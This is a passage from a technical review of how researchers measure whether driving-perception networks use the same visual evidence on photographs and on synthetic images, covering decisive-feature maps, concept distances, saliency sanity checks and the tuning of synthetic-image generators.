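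Safaei and colleagues checked how much changes in the map's total size and relocation within the map each contribute to the distance. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same cases. Depending on the system, the distance had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.75 with the change in total size, and of 0.13 to 0.86 with a second distance that ignores total size and registers only relocation. Size dominates for the drivable-area head and relocation for the other two systems. A large drivable-area distance is therefore weak evidence that the system is using a different part of the scene.

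Bad pairing can also inflate the distance between maps. Suppose a pole gives one cell of the real map a value of 0.04, all the other cells are zero, and the modeller placed the pole 40 pixels too far to the left. The system uses the same pole in both images, but the maps differ by 0.04 in two cells, so the distance is 2 × 0.04²/256, or 0.0000125. One misplaced pole could therefore account for a distance about as large as the average lane-line distance on the baseline generator's images, which was 0.0000127, though a misplacement well within a cell would mostly average out.

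### Naming the evidence

An engineer who learns that a pair has a distance of 0.00035 knows that something differs but not what to fix. *C-DFF* added a second comparison to help find what to fix. A separate network, Mask2Former, labels each pixel of both images with one of 19 concepts, such as road, building or car. The program reduces the labels to the same 16 by 16 grid, with one label per cell. A concept's *importance* is the average of the decisive map over all cells with that label. Each image gets a list of 19 importance values, with zero for any concept that is absent.

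The *concept distance* (C-DFF) is the mean squared difference between the two lists. In the 2 by 2 example, the real image has importances of 0 for sky, 0.04 for the pole and 0.02 for road (the average of 0.03 and 0.01). The synthetic image has 0.02, 0.01 and 0.025. The squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.000025, which sum to 0.001325. The other 16 concepts add nothing to this sum. Dividing it by 19, the total number of concepts, gives a concept distance of about 0.00007.

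The *concept shift* is the synthetic importance minus the real importance, with the sign kept. Here it is +0.02 for sky, −0.03 for the pole and +0.005 for road. This is the more useful result for debugging, because an engineer can look at how the generator draws poles.

Importance is the average value per cell. A pole in two cells with a value of 0.04 each therefore has twice the importance of a road that fills 80 cells with a value of 0.02 each, although the pole's values add up to 0.08 and the road's to 1.6. The concept distance then gives the pole and the road equal weight, which keeps the road from outweighing everything else but also lets a few noisy cells dominate the result.

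Averaging also discards position within a concept. If the system relied on the left side of the road in the photograph and just as much on the right side in the synthetic image, the decisive-feature distance would reflect the difference, but the concept distance would be zero.

Labelling mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the two decisive maps are identical, with 0.04 in the pole's cell and nothing in the sky, but Mask2Former misses the pole in the synthetic image and labels its cell as sky. The pole's importance falls from 0.04 to zero and the sky's rises from zero to 0.02, although the system behaves the same way. Thin objects are especially likely to be mislabelled because each cell takes its label from a single point, and a pole may be much narrower than a cell.

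Virtual KITTI 2 includes correct labels for every rendered pixel (Cabon et al.), so Safaei and colleagues could test this for the synthetic images. In *C-DFF*, they kept the decisive maps fixed and replaced Mask2Former's labels for those images with the dataset's own. The lane-line concept distance rose by about a tenth, from 0.0000228 to 0.0000252. The two sets of labels don't correspond exactly, and nobody has equivalent labels for the photographs.

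### Which concepts gain and lose

Across the benchmark in *Mechanism Parity*, four roadside features lost importance in the synthetic images: poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain (grass and other open ground). The 95% confidence intervals for these changes exclude zero. Sky, buildings and fences gained importance on average, but their intervals include zero, so the data don't establish a gain. The steering network whose reliance shifts from the lane edges to an artefact in the sky illustrates the danger well, but this benchmark doesn't show that such a shift is typical.

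The losses are hard to interpret, partly because an object has zero importance if the generator leaves it out of the image. If a pole is missing, a tester can't tell whether the system ignores poles. The largest average shift in the benchmark, 0.0205, was for poles in the steering system, on images from a generator whose output Safaei and colleagues class as a failure. They also trained three of the ten generators with a penalty on evidence from sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, which may explain part of the loss for vegetation and terrain. The penalty can't directly explain the loss for poles, because it didn't cover them.

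A month earlier, Safaei and colleagues had found a different pattern in *C-DFF*, which compared photographs with Virtual KITTI 2's own rendered frames rather than with a neural network's imitations of them. Poles gained importance for both YOLOP heads, by 0.0030 for drivable area and 0.0007 for lane lines. For steering, terrain gained the most (0.0097) and traffic signs lost the most (0.0090). The two papers differ in the images, in the number of pairs and in how the search chose its result, and any of these might explain the reversal. The loss of importance for poles is therefore best treated as specific to these ten generators' images.

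Individual pairs vary even more. For one frame at the intersection with the stationary camera, the lane-line head's evidence shifted away from pavement, traffic signs, poles and road, and towards buildings, terrain, sky and most of all riders. Safaei and colleagues warn that riders occupy only a few cells. Virtual KITTI contains no pedestrians, so a rider in an image that imitates it may well be a labelling mistake.

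### Other ways to compare what a system uses

Several groups have tried to examine more than the system's output using simpler methods. The most direct method is to compare the system's internal features, although Cheng and colleagues say that similar features only suggest a similar decision mechanism.

Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unreal Robotics Lab*, compared real and simulated features for three indoor scenes that they had rebuilt in a robot simulator. The average cosine similarity was 0.71. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match, and it is 1 when they are the same, whatever the lists' overall size. A tester can't tell from this average, or from any other summary of all the features, whether the shortfall from 1 matters to the decision.

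They also produced heatmaps with two common methods. *Grad-CAM* weights each channel of a late layer by how strongly a chosen output score responds to it, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part. *EigenCAM* finds the main pattern in a layer's activity without using the output, so it can show what is prominent inside the network but not what decided the result. Embley-Riches and colleagues judged by eye that the heatmaps centred on a traffic cone and the end of the corridor in both the real and the simulated hallway. Grad-CAM is much faster than a search over pixels, but it computes a weighted sum of internal activity without testing whether altering the image would change the output.

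Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, scored Grad-CAM maps for a car detector on KITTI and Virtual KITTI and for a lane-keeping network on a model car's track. They kept the parts of each map with more than half the maximum intensity and compared them with a mask of the vehicles or the lane, which are what ought to matter. Their "attention error" is, in effect, the share of pixels on which the map and the mask differ. They compared the error on simulated or translated images with the error on real ones.

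This error measures whether the detector relies on evidence inside the mask, whereas mechanism parity requires it to rely on the same evidence in both images. If the detector relies on the car ahead in the photograph and on a parked car of the same size in the synthetic image, both maps lie inside the mask and the error doesn't change, even though parity fails. If it relies on the same patch of sky in both images, the error is high on both, yet parity holds. A developer checking whether the system uses sensible evidence needs a mask of this kind, but a tester checking whether a simulated result carries over needs to compare the two maps with each other, since a system that relies on the sky in a real car should also do so in simulation.

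In *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations*, Park, Pahk and colleagues (2023) compared attention maps from a lane-detection network. They counted how often each intensity occurred in the maps and correlated the counts between sets of images. In the last layer they examined, the correlation between two sets of real images was 0.99. The correlation between real and simulated images was 0.97 when a neural network had made the simulated images more realistic, and 0.88 when they were unmodified. Between real images and random noise, it was 0.50.

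The order is encouraging, but counts of intensities don't record where each intensity occurs. In the 2 by 2 example, the real map has the values 0, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. A synthetic map with 0.04 in the sky, 0 at the pole and the two road values swapped would have the same counts, so this method would score it as a perfect match. The decisive-feature distance would be 0.001, almost three times the distance in the original example.

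Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, replayed one robot-arm movement in a laboratory and in a simulator, which is a good way to get closely matched pairs. They compared the attention maps of the robot's control network, π0, frame by frame, keeping the positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 over about 280 frames and all layers and attention heads of the part of the network that produces the movements.

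How much agreement 0.85 shows depends on what unrelated maps would score. Since attention is never negative, two maps always have some similarity. The real and synthetic maps in the 2 by 2 table have a cosine similarity of 0.69, while a uniform map, which favours no part of the image, would score 0.78 against the same real map. This effect is smaller for maps that concentrate on a few spots, but comparing mismatched frames would have provided a baseline for the 0.85. Averaging over all layers also hides disagreement in any single layer.

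### Why the distances can't be compared across papers

For one pair, *Quantifying Fidelity* (December 2025) reports decisive-feature distances of 0.361 for steering, 0.541 for drivable area and 0.712 for lane lines on uncalibrated images. The averages for the baseline generator in *Mechanism Parity* (November 2026) are 0.000238, 0.000150 and 0.0000127, which are smaller by factors of about 1,500, 3,600 and 56,000. Safaei and colleagues changed how they make the maps between the two papers, and the synthetic images did not improve by that much.

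The December version searches for a *mask*, which marks the pixels that the program must replace to change the output. A learned image model fills in the marked area, so it might replace a pole with plausible background. Safaei and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points and average the masks. They then pool to 16 by 16 cells and take the mean squared difference, as in the later papers.

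The distance is therefore calculated with the same formula but from different inputs. A mask records whether a pixel needs replacing, normally on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the later maps record how much the pixel's colour changed, typically by a few hundredths. If two masks differ by 0.7 in every cell, the distance is 0.49. If two of the later maps differ by 0.01 in every cell, it is 0.0001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.712 also means that the two masks together cover at least 71% of the grid, which is a lot for masks that are meant to be sparse.

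In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues explain that they made the switch because this paper was meant to name the evidence rather than compare ways of finding it. They treat the search as a module that a tester can replace. This is a reasonable design, but it means that the December results don't automatically carry over to the later measure, even though all three papers study decisive evidence on KITTI scenes.

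Distances also can't be safely compared between systems within one paper. An output shift of 0.1 means a change in angle for the steering system and a change in average probability for the lane-line system, and the searches differ in image size, number of steps and step length. Safaei and colleagues therefore compare distances only within a single system. In November, the average lane-line distance was about a nineteenth of the steering distance, but this doesn't show that the lane-line head uses its evidence more consistently. The lane-line average corresponds to a typical difference of 0.0036 per cell, which is less than one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the steering average corresponds to about four levels.

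## Checking that the evidence measure works

A steering difference of about four brightness levels per cell is small enough that it could come from the search that produced the maps rather than from the driving system. There is no known correct map to check them against. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmap methods, explains that people can annotate where an object is in an image but not which evidence a network used, because that evidence is internal to the network and need not lie on the object.

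Researchers can, however, build situations where they know part of the answer, or test whether a map changes when it should and only then. Safaei and colleagues ran several such checks in *Mechanism Parity*, and the results differed greatly between the three driving systems.

### A network that reads a planted patch

In the most direct check, Safaei and colleagues controlled which mechanism the network learned. They fine-tuned two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch near the top left. For the first copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle and the road was unrelated to that angle, so the network could only learn to use the patch. For the second, the patch was uninformative, so the network had to keep using the road.

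The training worked. The patch-reader's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the angle encoded in the patch, and their standard deviation was only 0.011 when the road changed but the patch didn't. The road-reader's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the original network's.

The team set the patch in each of 60 held-out frames to encode the original network's prediction, so the patch-reader could give the original's answer without using the road. Both copies had an output agreement of 0.66 with the original. This implies an average steering gap of at least about 4.7 degrees, so neither copy matched the original closely. But because their scores were equal, a tester who compared only outputs could not have told which copy used the road.

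The maps distinguished the patch-reader from the road-reader. The patch covers 4.9% of the frame, so a map spread evenly over the frame would have 4.9% of its total there. The patch-reader's map had 3.5 times that share (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 3.8), compared with 0.9 times for the original and 0.7 times for the road-reader. On all 60 frames, the patch-reader's share was more than twice the road-reader's. The decisive-feature distance from the original was 0.00049 for the patch-reader and 0.00023 for the road-reader, a ratio of 2.1.

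This is good evidence that the steering measure responds to a real change of mechanism, but it also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch's share of the patch-reader's map is 3.5 times 4.9%, or about 17%, so roughly 83% of the map lies outside the only region that has much influence on the output. An engineer would still notice the patch, because the map is about four times as strong there as elsewhere, but she would also find a lot of faint "evidence" in places that hardly affect the output.

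The smaller of the two distances, 0.00023, is between the maps of the original and the road-reader, which both use the road and processed the same images. It is close to the baseline generator's average distance between real and synthetic images, 0.00024. The comparison is rough, since fine-tuning may also have changed how strongly the road-reader responds to the road. Even so, a steering distance of this size can't by itself show that the system has switched to different evidence.

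The patch was always in the same part of the frame, which contains little of the road. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why the road-reader's share was below chance, and they haven't yet tried a patch that overlaps the road. They also tried a similar construction for the two YOLOP heads, but it failed because a patch's brightness can encode one angle but not a separate value for each of a head's 245,760 pixels. So for two of the three systems, they haven't directly shown that the distance rises when the mechanism changes but the output doesn't.

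### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They suspected that some popular explanation maps mostly traced the edges in an image, so they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output inwards, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal once the learned weights are gone. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

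Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

Safaei and colleagues ran the weight test on their own maps. For steering, the rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to 0.56 once all the weights were random, after a low of 0.44 partway through. For the YOLOP heads, the maps became almost constant, so there was no ranking to correlate. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights in all three systems. But 0.56 is a high correlation for a network with random weights, and the remaining similarity must come from the image, the network's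 architecture or the search itself. Safaei and colleagues attribute it to the sensitivity to image geometry that gradient-based methods are known to retain.

Part of the similarity may come from how the test compares maps. Sundararajan and Taly made this objection to a workshop version of the 2018 work in *A Note about* (2018). They were defending Integrated Gradients, a method they had helped develop, which multiplies accumulated gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline such as a black image. The original comparison had ignored the signs of the values and included pixels that were zero in both maps by construction. Two lists of random positive numbers reach a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions are set to zero. In the handwritten digits used for the test, nearly 80% of the pixels are black.

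When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation was near 0.4. They got about the same figure by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The correlation dropped to zero when they restored the signs. In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported results with and without signs and confirmed the drop. But they warned that a person looking at the maps could still mistake an untrained network's maps for real explanations.

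Decisive maps are also unsigned, because they record the absolute change in each pixel, so the 0.56 may overstate how little the maps depend on learning. This is only partly reassuring, because the decisive-feature distance compares the same unsigned maps. If part of a map depends on the image regardless of what the network has learned, that part will differ whenever a photograph and a synthetic image look different, and will increase the distance even if the mechanism hasn't changed.

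Passing the weight test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. The team also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the layers above do. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from their own research circle, did poorly on the weight test but beat plain gradients when the team blurred image regions and measured the effect on the output.

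The result of a sanity check can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure on one task may therefore be due more to the task than to the method.

### Repeating the search and changing the method

If the decisive maps were noise, a second search on the same image would give a different map. Safaei and colleagues ran the search five times on each of six KITTI frames, with a small random change to the starting image each time. The table shows the average rank correlation between the resulting maps, how well the distances agree with those from a second explanation method, and how far the searches in *C-DFF* typically ended from their target.

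| Check | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between restarts | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with the second method | 0.128 | 0.874 | 0.109 |
| Median distance from target, October 2026 | 0.404 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The first row rules out pure noise, at least on those six frames. On 36 pairs, the order of the ten generators stayed nearly the same when the team changed the grid used to divide the maps, from 8 by 8 up to 32 by 32 cells. But a search with a consistent bias would also give stable results, so these checks can't show that the maps are right.

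The team used plain gradients as the second method. They recomputed the distances for all ten generators on the 60 pairs from the two held-out drives, which gives 600 comparisons, and checked whether the two methods ranked these in the same order. The rankings largely agreed for drivable area, but the agreement was barely above zero for steering and lane lines.

If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution, these correlations imply that, for two of the 600 comparisons picked at random, the measures agree on which has the larger distance about 84% of the time for drivable area. For steering and lane lines, they agree about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

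This undermines any ranking of generators for those two systems. An engineer who chooses the generator with the lowest average steering distance might have chosen another if she had used gradients, and neither result gives her a reason to prefer one method. Collecting more pairs won't necessarily help, because averaging removes chance variation but not a systematic difference between methods. Ranking by distance could also mislead in the lane-line results, where the generator with the lowest average concept distance, 0.0000266, produced images that the team class as visual failures. Safaei and colleagues therefore use the distances to screen for suspicious cases across the benchmark and advise against treating them as precise scores for individual generators.

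A ranking for drivable area has more support, but 0.874 may overstate that support. The two methods aren't fully independent, since the search itself follows gradients. The drivable-area distance also depends mostly on the total size of the maps. The methods may therefore give similar results for how sensitive the system is to each image without locating the evidence in the same places.

### Choosing between maps that disagree

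Explanation methods often agree only weakly with each other. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared maps from many methods on 1,000 photographs. The average correlation was 0.48 for one image classifier and 0.22 for another.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, whereas the search looks for a combined change large enough to move the output by 0.1. If the network's response isn't linear, different pixels may matter in the two cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation: its scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the alterations must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. Gradients fail the first condition because they cover only tiny changes, while methods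 that alter the input more heavily tend to fail the second. The decisive-map search may also partly fail the second condition. Its penalties keep the altered image close to the original, but that image may still be unlike anything the driving system was trained on.

Safaei and colleagues would have reason to trust the search over the gradients. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, they chose a search of this general kind because researchers had found ordinary saliency maps to be inconsistent and easily disturbed. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly concludes from the 2018 tests that finding out what a model relies on requires altering the input and observing the result. This is a fair defence of the steering and lane-line maps, but a tester who dismisses gradients for those maps can hardly cite gradients as support for the drivable-area maps.

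She might try to settle it by experiment. The usual method is a *deletion test*, which blacks out the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how quickly the network loses confidence. But the network wasn't trained on partly blacked-out images, so its confidence may collapse just because they are unfamiliar. When Nieradzik and colleagues averaged deletion scores over 15 combinations of network and dataset, a map of random numbers did slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better).

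Their alternative changes each colour value by one brightness level, in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence, and then undoes the changes in the order given by the map. Random maps came last in all 15 combinations, as they should. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first overall, and plain gradients came second. However, the test uses gradients to choose the changes, so maps made of gradients have an advantage. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, points out that tests of this family also depend on how large the altered regions are and what replaces them. There is no neutral test yet, and testers should report these choices with their scores.

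### Steering searches that miss their target

The third row of the table concerns a more basic problem. *C-DFF* (Safaei et al.) reports that all 50 steering searches were "valid", meaning only that the program finished without a numerical failure and produced a finite map. The steering output for an unaltered image is only 0.1 from the target, so half of the searches ended at least four times as far from the target as they started. In those searches, the output must have moved at least about 0.3 away from the target, or at least about 0.5 toward and past it.

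The step size is a plausible cause. The optimiser, Adam, initially moves nearly every pixel by the same amount, however little influence it has. In the November settings this amount is 0.03, or about eight brightness levels. When all 39,600 values move at once, their small effects can add up and push the angle well past a target only 0.1 away. This might also help explain why so much of the patch-reader's map lay outside the patch.

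A decisive map is supposed to record a small alteration with a standard effect. Suppose the search shifts the angle by 0.1 on the photograph but by 0.5 on its synthetic counterpart. The synthetic map will probably have larger values, which will raise the distance, even if the network uses the same part of the road in both images. The larger alteration may also include many pixels that a shift of 0.1 does not need. The 50 images were all synthetic, so we cannot tell from the figures whether searches on photographs miss by as much. The steering results in *C-DFF*, such as the gain for terrain and the loss for traffic signs, are therefore weaker evidence than the results for the YOLOP heads, whose searches ended close to their targets.

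The November version partly fixes this by preferring small alterations. But its published rule for accepting an image counts movement in either direction and sets no upper limit, so a shift of 0.4 in the wrong direction would still qualify. The planted-patch experiment used the November search, so its success supports the November steering maps but provides little evidence about the October maps or the December 2025 masks.

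### Conspicuous objects

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present the most serious recent challenge to explanation maps. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks.

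The first network did use the watermark as a clue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped indicating the animal. But maps from five popular methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three networks. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been a real or useless clue in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight whatever stands out in the picture.

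The result for the network trained without watermarks can be interpreted another way. That network's score dropped from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87 on test sets with watermarks, so the watermark did affect its outputs, and a map of influence should mark it. The comparison between the real clue and the useless one is harder to explain another way.

The decisive maps did better in a similar test. The patch-reader, the road-reader and the original network all processed the same patch, which was equally conspicuous in each case, but only the patch-reader's map concentrated on it. This test was easier, though, because the patch-reader depended almost completely on the patch, while the cat-and-dog network could still use the animals.

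A more important difference for simulation is that the planted-patch experiment compared different networks on the same images, while a tester validating a generator compares different images on the same network. If the maps respond to conspicuous objects, that response is much the same for every network in the experiment and largely cancels out. It may not cancel when a photograph is compared with a synthetic image, because a generator may draw a kerb with more contrast than a camera would record.

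To cover this case, Safaei and colleagues added a cue of increasing strength to synthetic images, and the distance rose steadily for all three systems. But as they point out, any change to an image moves the distance, so the experiment can't distinguish a cue that the system uses from a harmless one. In an earlier attempt, they planted shortcuts in synthetic images using a simpler, gradient-based stand-in for the search, and found no significant response. They attribute this to the stand-in, not the measure. A decisive experiment would add two equally conspicuous objects to the synthetic images, one that the system uses and one that it ignores, and check whether the distance rises only for the first. The team leaves this kind of experiment for future work.

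## Tuning synthetic data to match outputs, and what happened inside

Two studies, both by the Warwick group (December 2025 and November 2026), have tuned synthetic driving images and then checked which evidence the driving systems used. Both rely on the decisive-feature distance, so its weaknesses also affect their results. The tuning procedure comes from the 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, who looked only at outputs.

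### The calibration loop

To calibrate a generator, an engineer runs the frozen system on a real image and on its synthetic counterpart, then computes a *loss*, a number that grows with the difference between the two results. She changes the generator's settings to lower the loss, generates the synthetic images again, and repeats the process.

Cheng and colleagues describe the generator as two stages. The first turns a description of a scene into an image. The second, the *calibrator*, alters that image without changing its size, and the engineer looks for the calibrator settings with the lowest total loss over all her pairs. Since she alters only finished images, she can do this even with a commercial simulator whose inner workings she can't see. She can try every combination if the calibrator has only a few settings, but if it has millions, she needs gradient descent, which traces the loss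 back through the system to the synthetic image, and from there to the calibrator's settings. This calculation uses the system's weights but doesn't change them.

The loss that Safaei and colleagues used in November 2026 has up to four terms:

loss = reconstruction + β × output + λ × evidence + λc × concept.

The reconstruction term trains the generator to reproduce the matching Virtual KITTI frame. Because ControlNet is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, this term is the model's error in predicting the noise added to that frame. The output term is the difference between the system's outputs on the generated image and on the photograph. The evidence term is the decisive-feature distance between those two images, and the concept term is the concept distance between them. Safaei and colleagues had introduced the concept distance a month earlier but used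 it only for diagnosis, so its use in tuning was new. The weights β, λ and λc set how much each term counts, and their values came from an automatic search.

The reconstruction term favours images close to the game engine's picture, while the other terms favour images that make the system respond as it does to the photograph. If the game engine's picture changes the evidence that the system uses, no generator can satisfy every term at once, and the result depends on how the terms are weighted.

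The evidence term also takes a lot of computation, because each decisive map comes from a search of 60 or 80 steps and training has to backpropagate through all of them. To reduce this computation, Safaei and colleagues used a much shorter search during training. That search also aimed for a larger change, one that flips the sign of the output, instead of the shift of 0.1 used in the final evaluation. Using different versions of the evidence distance for training and evaluation makes it harder for a generator to score well by exploiting quirks of the final measure, but the training signal may have been a poor guide to performance on that measure.

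### Three filters and three detectors

Cheng and colleagues wanted to tune for *safety-aware fidelity*, the fourth rung of the ladder of likeness. Their definition starts with a list of a scene's attributes, such as a nearby car in front, a distant car, and rain. A car detector can detect the two cars but not the rain. For automatic emergency braking, only the nearby car matters. To compare two images, the tester records what the detector found in each, keeps the entries that matter for safety, and checks whether they match. A synthetic image has safety-aware fidelity if its safety-relevant entries match those of at least one real image of the same scene.

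A synthetic image can therefore pass even if the detector misses the nearby car in both images. It should pass, because the simulated test then exposes a real danger.

They removed near-duplicates from KITTI by hand and chose 90 of the remaining images at random. They made three synthetic versions of each image. One used style transfer to imitate the look of the driving simulator CARLA, and the other two used ControlNet, one working from the edges in the photograph and the other from a depth map. They ran three public object detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD300) on all the images. Instead of doing a proper safety analysis, they treated small objects as too distant to matter, which they admit is an oversimplification. They counted *inconsistent predictions*, meaning safety-relevant objects that the detector found in one image of a pair but not in the other.

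The calibrator consisted of three ordinary image filters for contrast, brightness and sharpness. Each filter could take five values from 0.8 to 1.2, where 1.0 leaves the image unchanged, so there were 125 combinations. The table shows the results for the CARLA-style images, with filter values in the order contrast, brightness, sharpness.

| Detector | Best setting, safety-relevant objects | Inconsistent predictions, best and worst setting | Best setting, full output agreement |
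|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 and 123 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 and 244 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9 |
| SSD300 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 and 130 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 |

FCOS performed best with the highest available contrast and SSD300 with the lowest. A generator tuned for one detector is therefore probably mistuned for another, and a developer who replaces the detector should expect to tune the generator again.

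In six of the nine combinations of detector and image type, the best setting for safety-relevant objects differed from the best setting for full output agreement. This supports the claim that the two goals can conflict, but in three of the six, the settings differ by only one step on one filter, which could easily be chance with 90 images.

The gains were modest. The best setting gave between 3% and 19% fewer inconsistent predictions than the worst. The unfiltered images were one of the 125 combinations, so the gain over not filtering can't be larger than that. Even at its best setting, FCOS made inconsistent predictions on more than one safety-relevant object per pair. A wider range of filter values might help, because each of the nine best settings has at least one filter at the edge of the range.

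The count is a flawed target for tuning because it weights a hazard that the simulated test hides the same as a false alarm, so a setting could lower the total while hiding more hazards. Cheng and colleagues also picked each setting as the best of 125 and scored it on the same 90 images they used to pick it, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

They also tried to do without close pairing. ChatGPT described each KITTI image, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. They found it hard to control how many cars appeared and where, so they could no longer compare objects one by one. Instead, they compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed. This is a weaker target, because a detector can miss the same share of cars in two sets of images for different reasons.

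None of this reveals what the detectors relied on, before or after tuning.

### One frame of the highway drive

In the December 2025 study, the Warwick group tuned a generator in two ways for each of the three driving systems. Output-guided tuning was meant to use the output loss alone, while evidence-guided tuning combined appearance, outputs and decisive evidence. The most detailed comparison covers one pair, frame 750 of the highway drive. Lower values are better in every column.

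| System | Tuning | Appearance loss | Output loss | Decisive-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 0.610 | 0.0006 | 0.361 |
| Steering | Output-guided | 0.473 | 0.3908 | 0.278 |
| Steering | Evidence-guided | 0.385 | 0.0028 | 0.229 |
| Drivable area | None | 0.610 | 0.0172 | 0.541 |
| Drivable area | Output-guided | 0.477 | 0.0044 | 0.630 |
| Drivable area | Evidence-guided | 0.390 | 0.0044 | 0.577 |
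| Lane lines | None | 0.610 | 0.0019 | 0.712 |
| Lane lines | Output-guided | 0.421 | 0.0011 | 0.630 |
| Lane lines | Evidence-guided | 0.451 | 0.0013 | 0.635 |

The appearance loss is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The output loss is the squared difference in angle for steering, and one minus the mask overlap for the other two systems.

The drivable-area rows show the failure the group was looking for. Output-guided tuning cut the output loss by 74% but raised the decisive-feature distance by 16%. The absolute improvement in output was small, with the overlap between the two road masks rising from 98.3% to 99.6%. Evidence-guided tuning reached the same output loss and raised the distance by 7%. On this frame, the evidence term made the increase smaller but still left the system's evidence further from the real image's than it was without tuning.

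For lane lines, tuning for outputs reduced the output loss by 42% and the distance by 12%. The evidence-guided version did very slightly worse on both. The group suggests that matching the outputs may have happened to align the evidence for this system. This can happen in the toy system with two cues, where gradient descent strengthens whichever cue is already larger, and that cue is sometimes the right one.

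For steering, output-guided tuning multiplied the output loss by about 650. The gap between the real and synthetic outputs grew from about 1.4 degrees to about 36 degrees, although the tuning was meant only to close it. The group attributes this to overfitting to perceptual similarity at the expense of the output.

This is hard to explain if the objective contained only the output loss, because that objective doesn't reward the generator for looking right. The run may have kept an appearance term, as the output-guided runs of November 2026 did, which would fit the fall in appearance loss from 0.610 to 0.473. Alternatively, the tuning may have lowered the average loss over the training pairs but failed on this frame, or the optimisation may have gone wrong. Whatever the cause, the fall in distance from 0.361 to 0.278 can't show what matching outputs does to the evidence, because the outputs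 no longer matched.

The frame was also unusual. Among the pairs used to set the pass marks, 95% had a steering distance below 0.087, while this pair started at 0.361. The pair was above the 90th percentile for lane lines and just below it for drivable area. The search for decisive evidence is also partly random. The group averaged several searches per image to reduce the noise but gives no margin of error for this frame, so it is unclear how much of the 16% rise is noise.

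### Averages on held-out scenes

In the same study, evidence-guided tuning reduced the average decisive-feature distance by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines, compared with no tuning, on scenes kept out of the tuning. Output agreement rose by 0.178, 0.208 and 0.319 respectively. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of agreement of at most 0.005 for steering and 0.010 for the other two, so all three systems passed.

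These averages are much better evidence than a single frame, and they all favor evidence-guided tuning over no tuning. But the interesting comparison is with output-guided tuning. The evidence-guided loss also rewarded better appearance and closer outputs, and both improved a great deal, so those terms alone could have lowered the distance. In the group's illustrated example, the untuned image shows the road as a flat green surface. Almost any sensible tuning would fix that, and might well bring the system's evidence closer to its evidence on the real image.

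The sizes of these changes are hard to judge. The lane-line change of 0.008 is tiny on a scale where the 90th percentile was 0.582, but the steering fall of 0.064 is surprisingly large. Distances can't be negative, so the average steering distance must have started at 0.064 or higher, and 0.064 was the 90th percentile on the scenes used to set the pass marks. Either the held-out scenes were much harder for the steering network, or a few extreme pairs like the highway frame dominated the average.

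### Ten retrained generators

In November 2026, Safaei and colleagues tried tuning on a larger scale. They retrained all of ControlNet ten times and froze each generator before testing it. They trained the baseline generator on the reconstruction term alone. They added the output term for three output-guided generators, one for each driving system. They added the evidence term for three evidence-guided generators and the concept term for three concept-guided generators.

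The 96 test pairs come from the three drives used to train the generators, which should have favoured the tuned generators. The table shows how each tuned generator performed on the system it was tuned for, with distances in units of 0.0001.

| System | Generator | Output agreement (higher is better) | Decisive-feature distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Baseline | 0.359 | 2.38 |
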